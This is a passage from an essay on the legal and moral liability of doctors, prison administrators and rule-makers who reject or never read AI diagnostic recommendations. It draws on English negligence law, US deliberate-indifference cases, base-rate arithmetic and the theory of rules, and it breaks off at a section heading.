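Berz requires endorsement because doctors cannot reasonably check a model's architecture or statistics. Her main example of an endorsing body is the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues guidance to the health service in England. Regulators concentrate on safety and technical compliance, whereas NICE also assesses whether a tool works in clinical practice and is worth its cost. NICE's endorsement is evidence that a responsible body of doctors considers reliance on the tool proper, which brings the tool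 within *Bolam*. Berz accepts that ordinary professional custom could eventually provide the same evidence, but thinks most fields of medicine are far from having such a custom.

A model is outside its scope if the patient differs materially from those its makers designed it for. If it is within its scope and makes a high-confidence recommendation consistent with prevailing standards, Berz would expect a reasonable doctor at least to engage with the advice and question it where appropriate. A doctor could meet this modest duty and still reject the recommendation.

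"A recommendation that cannot be interrogated cannot readily ground a duty of compliance," Berz writes. The doctor has to be able to understand, in clinical terms, why the model made the recommendation, but does not need access to the model's code. Berz contrasts a bare score such as "malignancy risk: 0.72" with a screen that also shows the lesion's size and growth rate, the model's uncertainty, and whether the patient is unlike the people in the training data. Software can also estimate how much each input contributed to a result, or highlight the part of a scan that influenced it most.

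One of her examples shows why an alert on its own can mislead. Suppose 1 per cent of the women who attend routine screening have breast cancer, and the test detects 90 per cent of cancers but also gives a positive result for 9 per cent of healthy women. Among 1,000 women, the test will flag 9 of the 10 with cancer and wrongly flag about 89 of the other 990. A woman with a positive result therefore has about a 9 per cent chance of cancer, though her doctor may well guess 90 per cent. A doctor who doubts such an alert may be reasoning better than one who believes it. The doctor should still order a follow-up test, since a 9 per cent chance of cancer is worth investigating.

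Rejecting the advice of a model that meets all of Berz's conditions is not automatically negligent, but the doctor must give a clinically reasoned explanation, which should rest on considerations specific to the patient or on recognised limitations of the tool. Berz suggests that the tool's unavailability or the patient's informed refusal could be good reasons for not using an endorsed tool at all, but that mere "unease or anecdotal dissatisfaction" would not be.

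The interpretability condition is the easiest to dispute. Doctors prescribe drugs without knowing the fine details of the trials because they can rely on the trials to have met clear standards. A model that had passed equally demanding trials might deserve the same trust, even if nobody could explain its individual outputs. Berz replies that current validation of AI offers no such assurance. This is a good answer for now, but it would weaken if validation improved.

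Her conditions also leave out generative systems such as chatbots. eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors* mentions research in which ChatGPT Health missed serious medical emergencies in test scenarios. A general chatbot's recommendation therefore probably starts with less authority.

### The prediction that malpractice law will require the better machine

In *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), law professors Froomkin and Kerr and computer scientist Pineau made the much bolder claim that once machines are demonstrably better at diagnosis, American malpractice law will require doctors to use them. They argue that a doctor who then overrides the machine would be taking a "terrible malpractice risk", because the machine alone would have been more likely to be right.

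Froomkin and colleagues' argument relies on a change in how American courts define reasonable care. Doctors could once defend themselves by showing that they had followed their profession's custom, but by 2009 almost half the states had adopted an objective standard, under which a whole profession can be negligent. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington held that a patient under 40 should have had a cheap glaucoma test, even though eye doctors did not routinely test people of that age. Other courts did not follow the decision directly, but Froomkin and colleagues regard it as an early sign of the change.

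They also point to how quickly courts have accepted new technology. In 1910 a Washington court would not treat a missing X-ray as conclusive, because witnesses had testified that doctors used X-rays only "as a matter of extreme care". By 1928 an Oregon court accepted that failing to X-ray an injured eye could be enough to make out a case of negligence. Diagnostic software could spread even faster, because a clinic only has to send its data to a remote computer. But courts can adopt a technology too early. Initial studies suggested that electronic monitoring of babies during labour would halve deaths and cerebral palsy. Later research undermined those hopes, yet malpractice verdicts continued.

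Froomkin and colleagues did not welcome the future they predicted, because they feared that specialists would disappear and that new models would learn mostly from earlier models' decisions. They considered making doctors liable for overruling a machine only in cases of gross negligence, but thought this would encourage too many overrides. They preferred to define proper care as a machine plus meaningful review by a doctor, who would have to justify any override on the facts. This is close to Berz's position. Even under the law they predicted, a doctor who believes the machine is wrong has a duty to step in. The administrator who applied the 60-day rule cannot appeal to that duty, because she never thought the model was wrong.

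The evidence for their premise has become much stronger since 2019, though it is uneven. Berz cites a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of 2,100 written cases, in which groups of AI models were more accurate than 85 per cent of the doctors. Mixed groups of doctors and models did better than either alone, because the doctors and models made different mistakes. Microsoft has reported that one system was up to 85 per cent accurate on case studies where experienced doctors scored less than a quarter as high. But Berz also cites tests in which hospital models missed up to two-thirds of critical injuries. None of the favourable figures come from real patients whose doctors had to accept or reject the advice.

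The law has changed much less. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which issues guidance on how English law applies to new technology, published a statement on harms caused by AI. *Bolam* still applies, according to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026). In the United States, the law professor Sara Gerke told Medical Economics (2025) that doctors are safest using AI to confirm their own judgement for now, though she thinks the standard may shift. Mondaq's *Doctors bots and the buck* quotes a warning from Medical Protection, which defends doctors against claims, that they could be accused of negligence for rejecting a sound output and blamed for following a bad one. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against English hospitals, is drafting guidelines.

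Berz cites no court ruling on a professional or official who rejected an AI system's recommendation. Froomkin and colleagues' nearest parallel comes from aviation, where a court may infer negligence if a pilot switched from autopilot to manual control in a crisis.

*Bolam* also makes their prediction less likely to come true in England. Counsel's *AI new frontiers in clinical negligence* discusses a system that recommends something no responsible body of practitioners would support. A doctor who rejects the recommendation is probably safe from liability, even if it later turns out to be right, because her colleagues would have rejected it too. The protection is therefore greatest when a model has detected something that doctors have not.

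### The model as a specialist

The best reason for treating the model like a cardiologist is that its recommendation depends on the prisoner's own heart tracing and history. If the tracing had been normal, the model might well have recommended nothing. The 60-day rule produces the same refusal for a healthy man and for one about to have a heart attack. The majorities in *Colwell* and *Singleton* objected to policies that had replaced an individual assessment, and the model provides at least a rough one. Its developers may also have checked its predictions against thousands of outcomes, and most people don't have that much evidence about any particular cardiologist.

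The comparison with a specialist fits American prison law imperfectly. The Eleventh Circuit requires a doctor's diagnosis or a need obvious to any layperson. A model's output is not a doctor's diagnosis, and a layperson cannot read a heart tracing, so until a doctor signs the referral, the prisoner's lawyers might have to prove the need with other evidence. The Ninth Circuit's definition is easier to satisfy, because a reliable model's output could help show that a reasonable doctor would think the condition worth treating.

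One objection to giving an AI recommendation a specialist's weight is that the model hasn't examined the patient. Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024) describes a hypothetical case in which a hospital sends a young man home because an algorithm finds his blood results healthy. He dies of cardiac arrest six weeks later. The algorithm had not accounted for the many early cardiac deaths in his family, which a doctor might have asked about. But specialists also give useful opinions from scans and records without meeting the patient. Researchers can test how much the missing examination matters by comparing the model's accuracy with that of doctors who did examine the patients, though this can't supply a fact that nobody recorded about a particular patient.

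The prisoner's lawyers also cannot call the model as a witness. A cardiologist can explain under oath why she wrote "urgent" and what would have changed her mind. Froomkin and colleagues point out that there may be no practical way to examine a neural network's reasoning behind one decision. One advantage of software is that investigators can rerun the same version and change one input at a time to see what alters the result, provided the deployer has kept that version and the patient's data, and the system gives consistent answers. An engineer could then testify about the results, and a cardiologist about whether they make medical sense. Better validation would make that testimony more persuasive, but there would still be no witness who had made a professional judgement and could answer for it.

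A model can also be better on average but worse for a particular group. Suppose doctors diagnose 85 per cent of patients correctly in every group, while a model is right for 95 per cent of 900 ordinary patients but only 60 per cent of 100 patients with a rare condition. Overall, the model is right for 915 of the 1,000 patients and doctors for 850, but among the patients with the rare condition, doctors are right for 85 and the model for only 60. Researchers can largely meet this objection by validating the model on each group separately, and a model for prisons should have good results for prisoners. But they have to know which groups to test. Missed diagnoses may also take years to be discovered, as Froomkin and colleagues warn.

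The most awkward objection is that the model treats the prisoner as a member of a class, much as the rule does. If it gives him a 10 per cent chance of a heart attack, that means roughly 10 in every 100 past patients with similar readings (his "reference class") had one. More validation can confirm only the figure for the group, not whether he is among the 10 per cent. Berz compares this with judges' reluctance to accept population statistics as proof of what caused a claimant's illness.

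Her comparison seems less convincing for referrals. A judge deciding causation wants to know what happened, whereas anyone deciding on a referral must assess a future risk. The cardiologist, like the model, has to rely on what happened to similar patients. Unlike the 60-day rule, both choose those patients by features that affect the heart. The cardiologist still has an advantage over the model, because she can notice an unexpected fact and change her mind about which patients the patient in front of her resembles.

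A well-validated model's output can reasonably count as specialist evidence about risk. It is less useful as evidence that someone exercised professional judgement about the patient, which American courts have treated as important. A doctor who reads the output, checks it against the patient and signs the referral supplies most of that judgement.

### Whether a rule counts as an explanation

The administrator's explanation for refusing is not a reasoned explanation in Berz's sense. Berz requires a clinical reason. The explanation includes a fact about this patient, his release date, but that date has no bearing on whether the model read his heart tracing correctly. The administrator could give the same explanation for every prisoner with 40 days left, whatever the model had recommended.

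A general rule can justify rejecting an AI recommendation if the rule gives a medical reason that applies to the patient. Suppose the health service tells staff to disregard the model for patients with pacemakers, because its developers found that pacemakers distort the readings. A nurse who follows that rule is relying on a recognised limitation of the tool, and she does not have to work out the medical reason each time.

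A rule based on scarce resources is harder to classify. Berz accepts that a doctor may be unable to use a tool because it is unavailable, and a prison with no escorts may be similarly unable to act on a referral. That would explain the refusal without disputing the recommendation. But the administrator would have to show that escorts were unavailable in the week of the referral, and citing a rule that applies all year does not prove this.

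She might also argue that the people who wrote the rule had already weighed the risks, as *Bolitho* requires of experts. Their reasoning could then support her refusal even if she hadn't weighed the risks herself. Mulheron quotes a 2006 Scottish judgment, *Scott v Lothian University Hospitals NHS Trust*, that limits this argument. Under it, a professional practice is not conclusive evidence of prudence if the profession adopted it "as a matter of its own convenience" and the practice involves foreseeable risks that are easy to avoid. Under that approach, Elyea's admission that he may have written the Illinois rule mainly to keep things simple would have been damaging.

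### The cardiology referral with a model

Suppose the prison is in England and the model meets all of Berz's conditions. It has its safety marking, NICE recommends it for urgent cardiac referrals, its makers have tested it on prisoners, and the screen shows which changes in the tracing led to the recommendation. A prison doctor who refused the referral would have to explain why this man was different or why the model was unreliable for him, and the administrator cannot explain either.

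Berz's argument about averages does not help her much. A doctor can say that a model which outperforms the average cardiologist may not outperform him, and that the claimant must show the model was the better guide for this patient. The administrator made no diagnosis to compare with the model's. The colleague who looked at the tracing did diagnose a strained muscle, but it is hard to imagine a responsible body of doctors supporting that diagnosis unless the colleague has medical training.

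*Bolam* may not protect either of them. Mulheron notes that it covers any profession requiring special skill, but also quotes a leading textbook that confines it to professional decisions about treatment and diagnosis. Comparing 40 with 60 takes no medical skill. If *Bolam* did not apply, a judge could decide directly what was reasonable, and showing that other administrators would have done the same would not be a sufficient defence.

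The judge would consider how likely and how serious the harm was, and how much the precaution would have cost. The American judge Learned Hand expressed this as B < PL, meaning that failing to take a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the loss (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). English courts do not use the formula as a test, but it helps to show how the factors weigh against each other here. Suppose an escorted appointment costs £600 and would lower the man's chance of a heart attack that month from 10 per cent to 4 per cent. The referral is then worth making if a heart attack counts as a loss of more than £10,000 (£600 divided by 0.06), and almost any court would put the loss far higher. Berz warns that such calculations are useless if nobody can estimate the risk in the individual case, which is one reason she wants models that doctors can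 interpret.

If the model fails one of Berz's conditions, the administrator is less open to blame but may still bear some. If, for example, NICE has never assessed the model and the screen shows only the word "urgent", nobody has a duty to follow the recommendation. But Berz suggests that when the consequences are grave, a doctor who cannot see the reason for a prediction may have a duty to investigate further. Her point concerns doctors who rely on a prediction, but it seems equally sensible for someone about to reject one. When doctors and models disagree, she suggests automatic escalation to a human reviewer or a second medical opinion. The administrator could have asked the prison doctor to examine the man that afternoon, which would have taken little effort and broken no rule.

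The administrator who never opened the recommendation may say that reading it would have made no difference, because the rule would still have required her to refuse. The doctor in *Bolitho* made a similar argument about the tube, and it succeeded because a responsible body of doctors would have made the same choice for reasons the court found logical. The administrator would have to justify refusing even after reading the recommendation, and her only reason would be the 60-day rule.

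## What the overseer knew, or chose not to find out

The prison administrator refused the cardiology referral because the man had 40 days left to serve. She could have given that reason whether or not she knew he was in danger, and a jury would have to work out whether she knew before deciding if she was reckless. An AI system usually keeps better records than a doctor who sends a letter, but those records mostly show what appeared on her screen rather than what she thought.

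### Proving what an official knew

The simplest proof that officials knew of a risk is their own admission. In *Farmer*, officials had admitted that Farmer was "likely to experience a great deal of sexual pressure" in prison, and a warden had said there was a high probability that Farmer could not live safely in his penitentiary. The Supreme Court mentioned both statements when it sent the case back. The trial judge had apparently thought it decisive that Farmer never told the officials of any fear. The Court held that a prisoner need not have complained and can prove the officials' awareness with any relevant evidence. So a man who didn't know his heart was failing could still sue.

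If an official doesn't admit that she knew about a danger, jurors have to infer her knowledge from the circumstances. The Supreme Court gave the example of a case where officials had recorded the danger in the past and the defendant had probably come across that information. Jurors can also infer that she knew about a risk because it was obvious, but she can reply that she didn't notice it.

The standard in English negligence law is what a reasonable person would have known, but Berz notes that courts also hold defendants to any extra relevant knowledge they have. If the administrator used to be a cardiac nurse, she would also be held to what she knows from nursing.

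Professional knowledge can also help prove awareness in American cases. Rhonda Newsome died in a Texas jail while awaiting trial. The Fifth Circuit (2024) explained that she had Addison's disease, a shortage of certain adrenal hormones that can lead to a crisis needing immediate treatment. According to Corrections1, a news site for prison staff, the court found that the jail doctor's knowledge of the diagnosis could amount to knowledge of the risk. An administrator who read the same diagnosis might not know, as a doctor does, what untreated Addison's disease can do.

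The Fifth Circuit reached a different result over the death of Boykin, who ran half a mile from college police on a hot day in 2019 and died of a latent condition triggered by the run. One defendant mistook his symptoms for exhaustion, and another, who never interacted with him, relied on that assessment. The court held that neither the mistake nor the reliance on it was enough on its own to show deliberate indifference. The administrator would have a similar defence if a nurse had told her that the prisoner's chest pain was muscular, even if the nurse was wrong. She can't rely on the 60-day rule in the same way, because it contains no assessment of the prisoner's heart.

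### Refusing to look

In a footnote to *Farmer*, the Supreme Court said an official does not escape liability if he "merely refused to verify underlying facts that he strongly suspected to be true". In one of its examples, an official knows that some diseases are communicable and that staff are giving prisoners flu jabs with a single needle, but he refuses to listen to a subordinate because he strongly suspects she will explain the danger. Lawyers call this wilful blindness and generally treat it like knowledge. The Court added that judges should not let jurors turn it into a test of what the official should have known.

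Suppose the referral queue shows a red "urgent: cardiac" label beside the prisoner's name, and the administrator refuses the referral without opening the file, to avoid reading the details. She is in much the same position as the official who wouldn't hear about the needle. But if the queue shows only names and release dates, and one file in fifty contains an urgent recommendation, she has at most a faint suspicion about any particular file, so leaving it closed may be careless but is not wilful blindness.

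The rule also gives her an innocent reason for leaving the file closed. The officials in the Court's examples avoid information because they suspect what it is, whereas she may think the release date has settled the matter. Suspicion would be easier to prove if she normally opened every file but skipped this one, so she is better protected if she never opens any.

### What a log can prove

Even if the system logged the alert, the prisoner's lawyers still have to show that it appeared on the overseer's screen and that she read, understood and believed it.

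A timestamp can usually prove that the alert appeared, unless a colleague was using her account. Berz argues that courts may draw an adverse inference against a party that failed to preserve or disclose information it controlled. If the prison's log is missing, that party is the health service. It would be less fair to draw the inference against the administrator, who may need the same log to clear herself.

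Software can record how long the overseer had the page open and whether she scrolled down to the recommendation. Four seconds is too short to read a clinical explanation but long enough to read the word "urgent". A ticked box marked "I have read this" proves little if she had to tick it to close the page.

Her understanding depends on the wording and on her training. "ST depression" is a pattern on a heart tracing that can mean the heart muscle is short of blood, but few administrators would know that, whereas "high risk of heart attack this month" takes no training to understand. The clinical explanations that Berz wants models to give doctors would also make it harder for an overseer to say she had not understood.

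Belief is the hardest to prove, since an overseer may read and understand an alert but think it mistaken, as computer alerts sometimes are. In *Taylor v. City of Chicago*, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, police detained Robert Taylor because of an alert that they should have cancelled months earlier, since he had been acquitted of the charge behind it. The best evidence of the administrator's belief would be how she treated other alerts. If she approved every urgent cardiac referral from the same model when the prisoner had more than 60 days left to serve, she evidently trusted it.

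In the Eleventh Circuit, his lawyers would also have to prove that she knew her own refusal put him in danger. The log would help them if it showed that the system had warned her, before she confirmed the refusal, that refusing meant he would not see a cardiologist before his release.

### How much risk an alert indicates

An administrator who believes an alert does not necessarily know of a substantial risk, because the risk also depends on the base rate, the proportion of people screened who have the condition.

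Suppose the cardiac model flags 90 per cent of prisoners who have a dangerous heart condition (its sensitivity) and 9 per cent of those who do not (its false positive rate). A prisoner with the condition is ten times as likely to be flagged as one without it, so an alert multiplies the odds by ten. If the prison screens everyone on arrival and 1 per cent have the condition, an alert raises the odds from 1:99 to 10:99, or about a 9 per cent chance, the same result as in Berz's breast-screening example. If the prison screens only older men with chest pain, 20 per cent of whom have the condition, an alert raises the odds from 1:4 to 10:4, or about a 71 per cent chance.

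For 10,000 people screened, the results at four base rates are:

| Base rate | Correct alerts | False alerts | Chance that an alert is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 899 | 1% |
| 1% | 90 | 891 | 9% |
| 5% | 450 | 855 | 34% |
| 20% | 1,800 | 720 | 71% |

The alert could look the same on the screen in all four situations. These figures give the chance that the man has the condition, not the chance that it will harm him before his release. If a third of untreated patients with the condition had a heart attack within 40 days, an alert at the 1 per cent base rate would mean that he had about a 3 per cent risk of a heart attack in that time.

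No court has fixed the percentage at which a risk becomes substantial. In *Farmer*, the Supreme Court expressly left the question open for assaults. The severity of the harm presumably matters as well as its likelihood. According to Berz, English courts have sometimes found it indefensible not to refer a patient even when serious harm was unlikely. A surgeon must also warn a patient about even a 1 or 2 per cent risk of paralysis. A 9 per cent chance of a dangerous heart condition therefore seems enough to require a quick examination by the prison doctor. But if the base rate is 0.1 per cent, an alert alone is weak evidence that anyone knew of a substantial risk.

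The figure describes a group, but that doesn't help the administrator. The Supreme Court held that a prisoner may face an excessive risk "for reasons personal to him or because all prisoners in his situation" face it. Officials who know that some prisoners will be attacked can be liable even if they don't know which ones. An administrator who knows how often the alerts are right and dismisses all 981 in the second row knows that about 90 of those prisoners are ill.

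A statistician could do these calculations for the trial, but they would show only how large the risk was. If the administrator had never heard of base rates and took an alert to mean that the man was almost certainly ill, she may have been aware of a serious risk even though the true risk was 9 per cent. The man's lawyers would still have to show that 9 per cent was substantial.

### False alarms and stated error rates

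At the 1 per cent base rate, about ten alerts in eleven are false. An overseer who sees such alerts every day will probably start to skim them or dismiss them unread, which is known as alert fatigue. This makes it less likely that she read a particular alert or took it seriously, so a log showing that it appeared is weaker evidence of what she knew. Alert fatigue would be a less believable excuse where seven alerts in ten are correct.

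Fatigue may explain why the administrator did not know of the danger, but that alone would not make her ignorance reasonable. If she could have sorted the alerts by severity, or asked a nurse to check them, she may have been negligent. Fatigue also doesn't explain her refusal, which she based only on the release date.

Telling overseers the error rate could help either side at trial. If the screen shows that 71 per cent of patients with this alert have a dangerous heart condition, the administrator cannot easily claim to have thought the risk was slight. If it shows that ten alerts in eleven are false, that claim is more believable, though one in eleven is not negligible when the danger is a heart attack.

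The rate as usually stated is easy to misread. "False positive rate: 9 per cent" means that the model flags 9 per cent of people who don't have the condition. Many readers would take it to mean that 9 per cent of alerts are wrong, but at the 1 per cent base rate about 91 per cent are. An administrator who misread the only statistic on the screen in this way would think the danger much greater than it was, which would make her knowledge of it easier to prove.

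### Police supervisors and early-warning systems

American police departments have for decades used early-warning systems that count complaints, uses of force and similar events, and alert supervisors to officers who may become dangerous. These systems are a useful comparison because they are meant to make supervisors look at an individual. But they usually count past events rather than predict harm to a particular person, and the main cases concern cities, which courts judge by a different standard. Because a city has no state of mind, a court asks whether the need for action was obvious, without requiring proof that a particular person noticed it.

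The Second Circuit's *Vann v. City of New York* (1995) concerned a police officer, Raul Morrison. Nine civilian complaints against him between July 1982 and November 1983 led his commander to refer him to an early-intervention unit. The department later took away his gun and put him on restricted duty. In 1986 it returned him to full duty, although his precinct commander at the time considered him "violent-prone". Three more complaints followed. In February 1988, after his car and a bus collided, he threatened to shoot the bus driver, Walter Vann, and then beat him.

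The trial judge had dismissed Vann's claim against the city because the department had a system for monitoring problem officers. The Second Circuit reinstated the claim and sent the case back for trial. The monitoring office had the equivalent of 1.25 employees for about 200 officers on probation, and nobody routinely told it about new complaints. An investigator there testified that the office was not concerned about a new complaint unless the officer was found guilty. Yet the head of the department's psychological unit accepted that an unusual number of complaints could be a warning sign, however they were resolved. The court held that a jury could find deliberate indifference, because new complaints against a problem officer "should have been red-flag warnings".

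In 2002, New Jersey's attorney general found that the Camden police had a backlog of more than 350 uninvestigated complaints, and warned that a court could find the city deliberately indifferent. According to Police1, a news site for police officers, the department did not heed the warning. In a later lawsuit, the Third Circuit called the department's internal affairs unit "woefully deficient" at investigating complaints.

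Individual supervisors seem harder to hold liable. In *Joyce v. Dixon*, a case in New Jersey's federal district court, two women sued over violent arrests in 2018 by Joseph Dixon, an officer in the small city of Millville. He had used force 13 times in his first year on active duty, and later pleaded guilty to assaulting both women. The women's expert said the police chief, Jody Farabella, was on notice because tracking software had emailed him about Dixon's uses of force.

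The judge allowed the claim against the city to continue. She had intended to dismiss the claim against Farabella, but realised that his pending appeal left her without the power to decide it. To succeed against him personally, the women had to show that he took part in the violations, directed them, or knew of them and acquiesced. He was not directly aware of either arrest at the time, and none of the earlier excessive-force complaints against Dixon had been upheld. The department had also sent Dixon on a course in calming confrontations after an outside investigator raised concerns, so Farabella could say that supervisors had acted on at least one warning.

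The cardiology administrator had a more specific warning than Farabella did, because her alert named the prisoner and prompted her to decide about him, while emails about an officer's record do not identify the next person he will hurt. The health service looks more like New York's police department, especially if its staff routinely ignore alerts about anyone close to release. But the service could point to the Seventh Circuit's *Levy v. Marion County Sheriff* (2019), in which a man sued over being kept in custody after a judge changed his release arrangements. The court found no deliberate indifference because there was no evidence that the sheriff's office knew, or should have known, that its policy would fail. Similar evidence against the health service may be hard to find if nobody records what happens to prisoners after a refusal.

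### Whether the rule caused the ignorance

The monitoring office in *Vann* disregarded complaints until someone found the officer guilty, so it missed the pattern in them. The 60-day rule can have a similar effect. It gives the administrator no reason to read about the prisoner's heart, and if the health service does not follow up refused patients, the rule's author may never learn what happened to them.

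Philosophers have asked whether people are to blame for acts they commit in ignorance that is their own fault. In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), Holly Smith discusses a doctor who damages a premature baby's eyes by giving it too much oxygen. He does not know of the danger because he has not kept up with his medical journals. Smith calls the failure to read them a "benighting act" because it leaves him ignorant when he later does harm. He was trying to help the baby when he turned up the oxygen, so it is unclear whether he is to blame for the injury or only for neglecting his reading.

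Gideon Rosen argues in *Skepticism about Moral Responsibility* (2004) that someone who acts wrongly out of ignorance is to blame only if she is to blame for being ignorant. She is to blame for her ignorance only if it came from an earlier failure for which she is also to blame. If she did not realise that the earlier failure was wrong, the same question arises about that ignorance. She is therefore to blame only if the chain ends in something she did while knowing it was wrong. Rosen thinks we can rarely be confident that this happened, and so can rarely be confident in blaming anyone.

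On this view, to blame the administrator we would have to find a time when she knew she ought to check for urgent cases and chose not to. That might have happened at a training course, if the instructor told staff to read every recommendation and she decided it was too much trouble. If her managers had taught her that the release date was all she needed, Rosen would probably excuse her.

Critics of Rosen reply that ignorance can be blameworthy because of the attitude behind it. Someone who never wonders whether a sick man needs a doctor may care too little about him, even if she has never knowingly done wrong. This reply seems right for an administrator who could have opened the file with one click. It is less convincing if the software hid recommendations for prisoners whom the rule excludes, since her lack of curiosity then made no difference.

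The law does not follow Rosen consistently. Negligence does not require knowingly doing wrong. Deliberate indifference requires only knowledge of the risk, but courts generally look for that knowledge at the time of the refusal. So an official who arranged a year ago never to see medical recommendations, and who now suspects nothing, may lack the required knowledge.

Adopting the rule is often more plausibly the blameworthy act than applying it. Suppose 2,000 prisoners a year reach their last 60 days, and 1 per cent of them have a dangerous heart condition. Someone who writes the rule knowing these figures knows it will stop about 20 seriously ill people a year from seeing an outside cardiologist. She does not know their names, but *Farmer* suggests she doesn't need to. If she also knows that her reasons for the rule are not good enough, and she makes no provision for exceptions, she has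 knowingly done wrong, and even Rosen could blame her. If she honestly believes that prison doctors will catch the urgent cases, Rosen could not blame her, though she may still have been negligent.

People are more to blame for applying the rule once they know what it does. When the administrator refused the first man, she may not have realised that the rule could block an emergency referral. After his heart attack, she knows that it can. If she leaves the next prisoner's file closed, she can no longer say she didn't realise it might matter. The rule's author is also more to blame if a doctor reports the case to her and she leaves the rule unchanged. The Ninth Circuit called it a "textbook case of deliberate indifference" when California prison officials disregarded experts' repeated warnings that their COVID-19 policies were inadequate.

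A lawsuit can also end officials' ignorance. The Supreme Court held that prisoners can ask a judge to order a change before they are injured, and that the judge considers what officials know when the suit begins and afterwards. Once the evidence in court shows an intolerable risk, officials can no longer plausibly claim to be unaware of it. A prisoner with 40 days left may not have time to sue, but the service would have learned what it was doing from an earlier case about the same rule.

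## When a rule justifies setting recommendations aside

The person who wrote the 60-day rule is to blame for the refusals it causes only if her reasons for it were not good enough. Some rules should override a model's recommendation, and an overseer who applies one has done her job even if the case ends badly.

### What rules are good for

In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer describes a rule as a generalisation that people keep applying even where it fails to serve its purpose. A restaurant might ban dogs to spare its customers a nuisance, but the ban also keeps out quiet dogs and does nothing about noisy children. Yet anyone who waived the ban whenever it didn't serve its purpose would not really be following a rule. Every rule therefore produces some wrong results, and its defenders have to show that these are worth accepting.

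Overseers are often justified in following a rule, because people who decide case by case make mistakes too. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) cites a study of doctors treating atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. Differences in how patients respond to treatment did not justify most of the doctors' departures from the guidelines, and many of the doctors decided no better than chance. But the paper also cites research showing that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they know more.

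Discretion also leaves room for prejudice. Green writes that it relies on officials' individual judgement and morality, and that many people fear biased or arbitrary treatment by unelected officials. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) mentions research on pretrial detention in which judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for black defendants than for white ones. A rule without exceptions prevents this, although its author can still make the rule itself unfair. Under the 60-day rule, for example, a man serving an eight-week sentence could never see an outside specialist.

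Another argument for rules is that they treat people equally. Two prisoners with 40 days left get the same answer whichever administrator is on duty. Schauer thought this argument weaker than it looks, because a rule achieves equality partly by ignoring differences that matter, such as the state of a prisoner's heart. The argument is stronger when the differences among the people a rule covers are small, or when officials are bad at spotting them.

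Predictability is a more solid benefit of a rule. A prisoner with 90 days left can see that he should ask for a referral now. If a prisoner has only 50 days left, the prison doctor knows to write to a hospital near the prisoner's home instead. Nobody can plan like this around a model's recommendation, which may change with the next blood test.

A rule can also guard against errors that a model repeats everywhere. Careless doctors in different prisons tend to make different mistakes, but a faulty model used in fifty prisons may make the same mistake in all of them at once. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare hotline staff saw some wrong scores from a risk tool because a technical glitch had miscalculated some of its inputs. A fixed rule that ignores the model's output can limit the damage from such a fault. For example, a prison might require a nurse to see anyone who reports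 chest pain, even if the model rates him as low risk. But a rule applied in fifty prisons also repeats its own mistakes, so the best safeguards are rules that do little harm when they are wrong, as when a nurse makes an unnecessary visit.

The best argument for the 60-day rule itself is probably that it rations hospital visits fairly. If a prison can escort only four people a week to hospital, each exception takes a place from somebody else, and the exceptions may go to prisoners who write good letters or have lawyers. The prison can also reasonably favour a man with ten years left to serve over one who will be free to visit any clinic in six weeks. This justifies refusing referrals that can wait six weeks, but not urgent ones.

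Several of these arguments compare rules with human discretion, but the administrator has to choose between a rule and a model. Green notes that governments adopt algorithms partly for the consistency that rules provide, and critics object to the rigidity of both. A model with stable settings will not favour the administrator's friends either. The rule still has some advantages over the model. Anyone can check that 40 is less than 60, the public can find out who chose the number, and the number stays the same when the supplier updates the software.

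### Policies and exceptions in English law

The leading English decision on how firmly a public authority may stick to a policy is the House of Lords' *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Minister of Technology* (1970). A 1966 Act provided that the Board of Trade "may" pay businesses a grant, normally 20 per cent of the cost, towards new industrial equipment. The Board decided to pay nothing for items costing less than £25 each. British Oxygen had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each, so the limit could have cost it around £800,000.

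The company argued that the Board was not entitled to adopt a rule for using its discretion. Lord Reid, whose speech three of the other four judges adopted, disagreed. He saw no great difference between a policy and a rule, and said that a large authority that has handled many similar applications will almost certainly have developed a policy precise enough to be called a rule. He did not object to this as long as the authority is "always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say", though it need not hold an oral hearing. The officials had carefully considered everything the company told them, so they could keep their £25 limit.

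Lawyers call the forbidden conduct fettering a discretion. Reid relied on a 1919 case in which a company called Kynoch wanted to build a deep-water wharf on the Thames. The Port of London Authority refused because Parliament had made it responsible for providing wharves. The court upheld the refusal because the Authority had first considered the application on its merits. Lord Justice Bankes distinguished between a public body that hears each applicant and then applies its policy unless the case is exceptional, and one that has resolved not to hear applications of a certain kind at all.

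Viscount Dilhorne agreed with the result in *British Oxygen* but doubted whether this contrast suited a case like the company's. He thought it "somewhat pointless" for the Board to consider applications that were bound to fail under its policy, though people could still ask it to change the policy. He also rejected the company's argument that its purchases should be counted together, because a firm buying thousands of cylinders might then get a grant that a firm buying a few could not.

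His doubt is reasonable for gas cylinders, since £20 cylinders are much alike and an official will rarely learn anything by looking closer. Patients differ far more, and the man with the dangerous heart tracing has a very strong claim to be exceptional. The health service might reply that the rule's author knew some prisoners near release would fall seriously ill, so another urgent referral is nothing new. That reply would be fair if she had considered those cases and arranged other care for them. If she had not thought about them, the recommendation raises a consideration that her rule did not take into account.

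If the prison is in England and the service has a statutory discretion over referrals, an administrator who reads each recommendation and looks for anything exceptional probably complies with *British Oxygen*, even if she refuses nearly everyone. An administrator who refuses files without reading them has "shut [her] ears", in the phrase Reid took from Bankes. The doctrine would not help the prisoner if Parliament had enacted the 60-day limit, because the service would then have no discretion to fetter.

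The doctrine is about whether a decision is valid. A court that finds an authority has fettered its discretion will usually set the decision aside and tell the authority to decide again, without needing to find anyone at fault. In *Singleton*, American judges similarly objected to "blind adherence to a blanket policy", but they were considering whether officials had been deliberately indifferent to a patient. *British Oxygen* therefore supports requiring a route to exceptions more than it supports blaming an administrator who lacked one.

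### A simple model of the costs

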